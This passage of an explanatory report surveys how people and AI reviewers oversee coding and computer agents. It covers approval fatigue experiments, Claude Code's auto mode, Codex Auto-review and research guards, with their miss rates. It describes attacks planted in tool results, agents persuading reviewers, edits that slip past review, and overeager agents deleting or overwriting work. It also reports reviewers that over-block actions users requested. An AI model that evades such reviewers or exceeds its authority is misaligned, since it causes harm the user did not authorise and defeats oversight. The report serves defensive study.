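If the person refuses an action, the agent needs to know what to do instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave users three ways to respond to each proposed action. They could let it proceed, describe what was wrong so that the agent would propose something else, or choose an action and fill in its details themselves. The 124 participants who had these options specified their own action 445 times and gave feedback on a proposed action only 91 times. Any new proposal from the agent also needs the user's approval, because their earlier answer does not cover it.

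### How often people stop a harmful action

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on this question. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous.

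Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human tester to the AI reviewer would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer was most needed. The 5% figure is based on only six cases.

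The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. In the earlier cost example with irreversible harm, this fall would cut the value of one review from about $8.50 to $2.50. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. If testers who got through many prompts tended to click quickly, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

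The testers also had no work of their own at stake, so 13.6% may be a poor estimate for people working on their own projects. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy a month's work, or less carefully after approving thousands of harmless ones. The gap between the two reviewers is too large for sampling error to explain, but the published results cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how often either reviewer would have blocked a harmless one. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the article that announced the AI reviewer as the default. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

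Hospitals have a longer record of people dismissing warnings. Software for prescribing drugs alerts doctors to possible allergies, interactions and wrong doses. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A doctor may have good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact and then monitor the patient, so these figures don't show how many overrides were mistakes. High approval rates for agents' actions likewise don't show how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic could measure mistaken approvals only because it planted a command that everyone should have refused.

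People did much better in Yan's experiment. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Thirty-four of the participants decided on each action individually, and they blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

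Yan's result may differ from Anthropic's for several reasons. Yan's participants read about everyday consequences in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreaching, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The session also ended after 18 actions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

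A second group in Yan's experiment provides a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. An AI model first screened the 18 actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The 44 participants in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, which is no improvement. The session was probably too short for much fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day. In this session, the AI's screening did little good because users approved almost half of the overreaching actions it flagged.

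Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Among the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody asked for it, but a user may welcome the offer. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people kept the assistant to its original task, and only partly how often they prevented actions they would regret.

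### Deciding before the agent starts

In Yan's experiment, setting rules in advance worked less well than deciding on every action. The remaining 35 participants set four rules before the simulated day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, this was 20.1 percentage points lower than for the participants who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than for the group with AI screening, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

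Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the program sent most decisions back to them during the day. Users approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In the private-information category, "never" would have stopped every overreaching action without blocking anything the tasks required, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The others could not have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open must have seemed prudent.

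When the program did ask, these participants allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for the participants who decided on every action and 46.1% for the group with AI screening. The reason for this is less clear. People who have written rules may feel already protected, but Yan's data cannot confirm this, because the rule-writers saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules covered. They did not seem to be following settled preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether the assistant should ever take certain actions. When an action they had answered "never" to came up at a prompt, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

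Yan registered the main analysis before collecting the data, which makes the overall result more credible. Yan later added participants to the rule-writing group alone, so recruitment was not fully random, but the original random sample showed a similar gap of 25 points. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so this feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

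Users can also decide early by reviewing the agent's plan. He et al. tested this separately from reviewing actions, with 248 participants in four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, and one could do both. In the fourth, the agent planned and acted without user involvement. All participants did the same six tasks in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The initial plan was flawed in three tasks and correct in the other three. The table shows how often the final result was correct in the three tasks where involvement made a statistically significant difference.

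| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Reviewing the plan and reviewing the agent's actions each helped with errors that arose at that stage. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. Only participants who could edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who reviewed its actions sometimes caught this, while those who had seen only the plan could not.

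Editing also lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been correct to begin with, and in the alarm task this led to more failures. Some of the damage came from the strict format that He and colleagues required, which a more capable agent would not need. But present-day agents also write good plans more often than GPT-3.5 did, so users have more good plans that their edits could make worse.

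Participants were poor at telling which plans to trust. Among those who could not edit the plan, between 79% and 97% said they trusted each flawed plan. Reviewing the plan or the actions did not make people's trust match the agent's performance more closely, and it made the work more demanding. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read plans and have opinions about them, but these results suggest they may still accept a flawed plan because it looks reasonable.

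### What reviewers overlook

Reviewers might do better with a clearer record of what the agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this question, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent browses the web, shows its steps beside screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

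In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Putting a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Comparing the price of an aquarium's annual passes with that of daily tickets went wrong in ten of twelve. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six cases but did not arrive at the right answer in any of them. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and several noticed something suspicious but decided not to look into it.

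Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three shorter ways of presenting the record. In this study, the agent had already finished, and participants judged whether its answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants in the study by He and colleagues may have trusted flawed plans for the same reason.

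The final study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

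When participants did catch an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. The confidence interval for this difference narrowly includes zero, so even the improvement in speed is uncertain. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may partly explain this, because the researchers prepared it from the agent's own account and it could not show whether that account was true. If the agent had wrongly reported that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

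In the last two studies, participants judged finished answers rather than actions awaiting approval. Someone approving an action has less information, because the result does not exist yet, and usually has less patience than someone whose only job is to find errors. The studies' findings are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well people would review a pending action with the same displays.

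Watching an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that gives consent to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. The tasks covered 16 kinds of dark pattern. To supervise the agent, participants watched a recording of it. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it play, or disagree by skipping ahead.

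Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates improved in ten, stayed the same in four and worsened in two. The largest gain was for preselected settings, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% avoided when supervising. For websites that forced users to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each rate is based on about 11 people, so one person's decision changes it by about nine percentage points.

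Some of the improvement may also have come from the agent rather than from human oversight. The study compared a person working alone with a person supervising an agent, and the researchers had picked Operator because it avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested. Participants also avoided manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the task unfinished and does not require the person to recognise the manipulation.

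Participants noticed manipulation slightly less often while supervising the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, because people followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent was doing something, which took their attention away from the website. An approval prompt that shows only the agent's chosen option could have the same effect, so a prompt for a purchase might also show the main alternatives.

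### Choosing when to ask

The timing of a request also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents and found a common sequence. The user checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, tells the agent how to correct the first mistake and waits while the agent redoes the rest. Checking more often takes more of the user's time, but it leaves fewer steps to search and repeat after a mistake.

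Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. If every step takes the same time, the expected time from *i* to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) [*d*(*m* − *i*) + *k* + *r*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)].

Here *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step, *k* the time to explain a correction and *r* the time to redo one step. The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. *V*(*x*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *x*. The program starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each step.

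For example, suppose a task has two steps, and confirming takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 20. We can leave out corrections because they take the same time under any schedule. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, checking only at the end takes about 14 seconds on average and checking after each step takes about 17. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, checking only at the end takes about 41 seconds and checking after each step takes about 36. A less reliable agent should therefore ask more often, even if the only goal is to save time.

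Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant completed tasks with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

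The simulated agents were unreliable by present standards. They got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so only about a third of their runs would have been error-free. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 12-step task without error 89% of the time, and the model would schedule fewer checks for it.

A more serious limit for safety is that the model treats every mistake as one the agent can fix by redoing the work. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person at step three, a checkpoint at step four is too late. The model also assumes that a user who checks a result can tell whether it is correct, and the other experiments give good reason to doubt this. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money and risk as well as time, and adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions. Designers could use the harm condition for reviewing first to place those checkpoints,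 and the time model to schedule the rest.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the EU's AI Act requires for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

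These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the change covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. An agent that tidies a code repository would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

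Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a provider could choose approval gates, monitoring with a stop button, or both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that asking overseers would not establish whether their oversight is effective, since Yan's participants felt in control whether or not they were well protected. It would be more informative to plant known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did, and count how many errors the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

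### Which designs improved detection

The table separates the effect of each design on catching errors from its effects on speed, effort and confidence.

| Design | Catching errors | Speed, effort and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer instead of a person (Anthropic) | Large improvement | No decline over long sessions |
| AI screening before a person decides (Yan) | No improvement | Fewer prompts |
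| Rules that users write in advance (Yan) | Worse | Fewer prompts, no reliable saving in time |
| Editing the plan (He and colleagues) | Better for one flawed plan, harmful to correct plans | More mental effort |
| Reviewing each action (He and colleagues) | Better in one task of six | More effort |
| Checklist linked to the record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | No improvement | Probably faster, more confident when wrong |
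| Supervising an agent on manipulative websites (Tang and colleagues) | Better avoidance, lower awareness | More mental effort |
| Scheduled checkpoints (Zhou and colleagues) | Not measured | Faster, and most users preferred them |

The only large improvement in detection came from replacing the human reviewer. Human review helped most when people could compare a concrete result with what they had asked for. In He and colleagues' trip task, some participants noticed that the itinerary did not match their request. On one of Tang and colleagues' websites, which added an extra item to the shopping cart, every participant who supervised the agent avoided the trap. The testers did badly at judging whether a technical command was dangerous, which takes knowledge and sustained attention. These results favour using the approval step to ask users what they meant, such as whether "old branches" includes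 those on the server, and leaving routine checks of commands to an automatic reviewer.

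## Tests of AI reviewers that judge proposed actions

In Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 testers, an AI reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. Two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now let such a reviewer answer most of the permission requests that used to go to the user. They differ in which actions the reviewer checks and how much of the agent's own account it reads.

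### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many actions never reach its AI reviewer. Claude Code runs tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, without review. It also runs any action that matches a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, and edits files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits afterwards through version control. Broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, stop applying in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

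Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter, which is instructed to block when in doubt, first produces a single token (a word or fragment of a word) that means either block or allow. An action that the filter allows runs at once. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer rereads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Both stages get the same text except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

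The reviewer checks the action against more than twenty rules for blocking, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as destroying data, switching off security logs and running code from an untrusted source. The reviewer has to judge a command by what it does rather than how it looks, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the script's contents. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion in the branch example.

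After a block, the agent continues the task. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around it. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt, although the user becomes involved again after several blocks in a row.

The reviewer also runs a check when an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, a second agent it starts for that task. The subagent then gets its instructions from the main agent, and a reviewer watching only the subagent would mistake them for the user's. If the main agent has misread the user's request to "clean up old branches", the handover is the reviewer's last chance to compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

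### Judging actions without the agent's explanations

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes everything else the agent wrote and all its tool results.

Anthropic removed the agent's text so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent can do this without bad intentions. For example, if it mistakenly writes that it definitely created a branch, a reviewer that reads this may believe it. Anthropic removed the tool results because outsiders can plant instructions in them. A reviewer that never reads a malicious web page is not exposed to its instructions, but can still see that the agent is about to send passwords to an unknown address.

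Anthropic's tests of the alternatives supported this choice. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, its miss rate was lowest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the branch example, the server's list might show who last worked on each branch, but the reviewer would not see it. Anthropic has since restored some of this context. The reviewer now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. The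 surrounding program checks these facts itself, so the agent cannot misrepresent them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the history on the server. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

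*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether reviewers can recognise what a user has authorised by placing the same operation in four contexts with different authorisation. In one set of 24 related pairs, one model judged both members correctly in only four pairs, while two others did so in 20 and 23. Models therefore seem to vary a great deal in this ability, though authorisation may be clearer in a written test case than in a long working session.

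Other researchers have built reviewers that do not read the agent's reasoning. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full proposed tool call. It blocks the action if the reviewer fails or takes too long to answer.

### How Codex Auto-review decides

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask for approval to do anything further, such as reach the network. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials,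 the first agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

This reviewer reads more than auto mode's does. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only commands to look things up, though it rarely does, so it could discover that "abc123" came from a list of the user's jobs. However, the agent or an outsider might influence the reviewer through the text it reads, and Trębacz and colleagues report cases from their own testing in which the reviewer was misled into approving a command. No published comparison isolates the effect of this difference between the two products.

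A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The approval does not extend to similar actions, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it.

Both designs leave some actions unreviewed. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that used ambiguous permissions. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often made the change by editing project files instead. These edits accounted for 93 actions, or 36.8% of all those that changed something, and none of them went through auto mode's reviewer. A sandbox has a similar gap, because an agent can damage files in a folder where it is free to write. Version control can repair much of this damage, but not if the edited file controls a live system that applies changes immediately.

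### Offline results

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on three sets of actions that it had collected or generated beforehand.

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

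The reasoning stage considers only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can only reduce the number of blocked actions. It releases about 810 of the 850 harmless actions that the filter alone would have blocked, along with a few harmful ones.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use but also the least certain. The reviewer missed nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the reviewer to catch too.

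In August, Anthropic reported a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the successful attacks and strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it the extra repository facts described above. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. On a separate set of attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 7% does not replace the earlier 17% miss rate, which was measured on 52 actions by an agent trying to help rather than on deliberately malicious attacks.

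Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review in April. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, mostly because Auto-review rated the added cases too minor to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in real work. This measure assumes the users were right, which is doubtful given how readily people approve things. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic overeager actions does not show that it is better than auto mode, which was tested on real ones.

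In July, at Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same planted instructions, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Little of this gap is due to the reviewers, because with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's safeguards therefore cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

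### When harmful actions are rare

As in the earlier example with invented rates, most blocks are mistakes when harm is rare, even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful. At auto mode's March rates, the reviewer blocks about eight of them, along with about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Only about eight of its 48 blocks, or roughly one in six, are correct.

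In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, the share of blocks that are right is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*],

where *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. The table shows how strongly this depends on *p*.

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Blocks that are right, both stages | Blocks that are right, fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 1% |
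| 100 | 68% | 10% |

A person alerted to these blocks would soon start dismissing them. Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning each block to the agent, which does not start ignoring blocks after many mistaken ones.

The reviewer can be worth its cost even though a low share of its blocks are correct. With the values from the earlier cost example (one action in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful action causes $50,000 of irreversible harm), each review prevents about $41.50 of expected harm. False blocks would outweigh this benefit only if each one cost more than about $10,000.

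By the same arithmetic, adding the reasoning stage to the filter prevents about $5.20 less harm per action but causes about 0.08 fewer false blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a false block costs more than about $64. A retry by the agent may well cost less. A developer could therefore reasonably use the strict filter alone for a small class of irreversible, high-stakes actions and keep both stages for the rest. The dollar values are invented, and the calculation ignores the chance that the filter alone would block so many actions that the work stops.

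### Checking against a plan, returning feedback and predicting consequences

Researchers have tried designs that give the reviewer something better to judge by, or something more useful to do than block.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) compares each proposed action with a plan that no outsider could have influenced. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes down the actions the request should need. PlanGuard allows an action that exactly matches an entry in the plan and blocks one that uses a tool not in the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the details differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when a date is in another format.

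On a benchmark of 1,054 planted instructions, PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless actions. The design needs its second model to be usable, because exact matching alone blocked 27% of harmless actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The starting rate was high because Gong and Deng had told their agent to obey any command it found in a tool's results. The benchmark also suited a list of permitted tools, because it uses separate sets of tools for users' tasks and for attacks.

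The method is weaker when the details come from outside the user's request. If the user says "pay the bill in the email", the plan can include a payment but not the amount or the recipient. Ambiguity in the request also carries over to the plan, so a planner given "clean up old branches" might include a deletion on the server, as the agent did. The second model also reads the agent's reasoning, so the agent could persuade it in a way that auto mode prevents.

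Blocking a whole action can also throw away legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read a web page with a planted instruction might propose both to finish the user's summary and to send the user's files to a stranger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a reviewer that can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". If it answers "update", it explains what is wrong, the agent revises its plan, and the reviewer checks the new version, for up to three revisions. In 93% of cases, one revision was enough to reach a decision to proceed or refuse.

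Across four agents, Sun and colleagues' system, TRIAD, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised completion of the user's original task from 28.45% to 68.60%. Task completion matters because a reviewer can reach a low attack rate by refusing nearly everything. When Sun and colleagues put an existing reviewer into the same system with one of the agents, the success rate of attacks through tool results fell to 4.24%, but the agent completed only 0.59% of its tasks. Before training, the same underlying model let through only about 5.5% of attacks on average, but the agents finished only about 26% of their tasks. Sun and colleagues accepted the increase in successful attacks, along with the delay of extra checks and revisions, in return for more completed work.

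*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer designed for harm that builds up over individually harmless steps, as with the customer list that ended up in a public folder. The reviewer keeps a compact numerical summary of the trajectory, updates it at every step and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It uses the prediction to calculate one score for the risk that the action causes immediate harm, and a second that also accounts for risk building up over recent steps. It blocks the action if the first score reaches its threshold, holds it for a cautious response if only the second score reaches its own threshold, and otherwise lets it pass.

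Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. They recorded the highest score in each run and placed the threshold so that only a chosen share of runs exceeded it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, for example, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores. This controls the false-alarm rate per run, which suits long tasks better than controlling it per action.

On a benchmark of slowly accumulating risk, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps before that action, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for reviewers that reason in words. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 27 runs of each kind, and these runs came from the same benchmark that Lin and colleagues used to train DreamGuard and set its thresholds.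 With the same thresholds, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. A company would need to recalibrate DreamGuard on its own agents' work before relying on it.

### From single judgements to whole tasks

Most tests of reviewers score one judgement at a time, and a reviewer can score well on such a test by tending to judge actions unsafe. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one existing reviewer judged 98.8% of unsafe actions correctly but only 26.5% of safe ones. To train a more balanced model, they generated pairs of trajectories that are identical until one takes a harmful action and the other takes a safe one. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the model could not learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous. During training, they gave more weight to whichever kind of action the model was judging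 less accurately.

On two benchmarks of planted instructions, StepGuard cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, from about 23% to about 5%, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. Part of this result comes from the balanced weighting, which improved ordinary task success by more than five points on each benchmark compared with standard training and let through only 0.3 points more attacks. On a benchmark that includes openly harmful requests, StepGuard cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell much further than on the other two benchmarks, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

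Unsafe actions are harder for a reviewer to catch when the user's instructions are harmless, since nothing in the request or the surrounding text looks suspicious. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well models could classify 324 actions on a computer desktop as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time, but only 50% of the time on actions from tasks with a hidden trap. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. Clearing everything would complete the request but also delete history that the agent should leave alone.

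The researchers then let an agent carry out 45 such tasks. Without a reviewer, it completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as the reviewer, it again completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and two stopped early. The reviewer turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded. It judged single actions with nearly 80% accuracy, yet barely improved the outcomes of whole tasks because it missed much the same traps as the agent. These were models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

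### Replaying a run to measure a supervisor's effect

We can tell whether a reviewer's intervention helped only if we know what would have happened without it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated office where they could find this out. Agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock records for an online shop, with traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name or a memo with an uninformative title. A program checks the final records exactly, to the cent, so no person or model has to judge the result.

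Every tool in the simulation gives the same result from the same starting point. To return to the moment before a given step, the software repeats the earlier actions and checks that every response matches the original. It then runs a replacement action, and the same agent continues alone from there.

The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis therefore run a placebo, in which they restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue. They do both five times. If *Y* is 1 when a continuation succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score for replacing the original action *a*ₜ at step *t* with *a*′ is

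score = average of *Y*(*t*, *a*′) − average of *Y*(*t*, *a*ₜ).

In one run, an agent failed because its email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five in the placebo, so the correction scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then never succeeded, compared with three times out of five in the placebo, so that correction scored −60. Without the placebo, it would have looked useless rather than harmful. The placebo also matters for the overall results, because restarting at a random step with no correction led to success 27.7% of the time.

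Canale and Soulis used the method to test live supervision on 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. They had selected failures and successes that the agent nearly always repeated. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, an email or declaring the task complete, a supervisor received the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about how the run would end. They deducted five points for each intervention to represent the interruption.

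Five models served as supervisors. Four of them also did a second task, in which they were given each complete failed run, were told that it had failed, and chose one correction.

| Supervisor | Net gain over all 87 runs | Gain on failing runs, live | Gain on the same runs, afterwards | False alarms on 25 good runs | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
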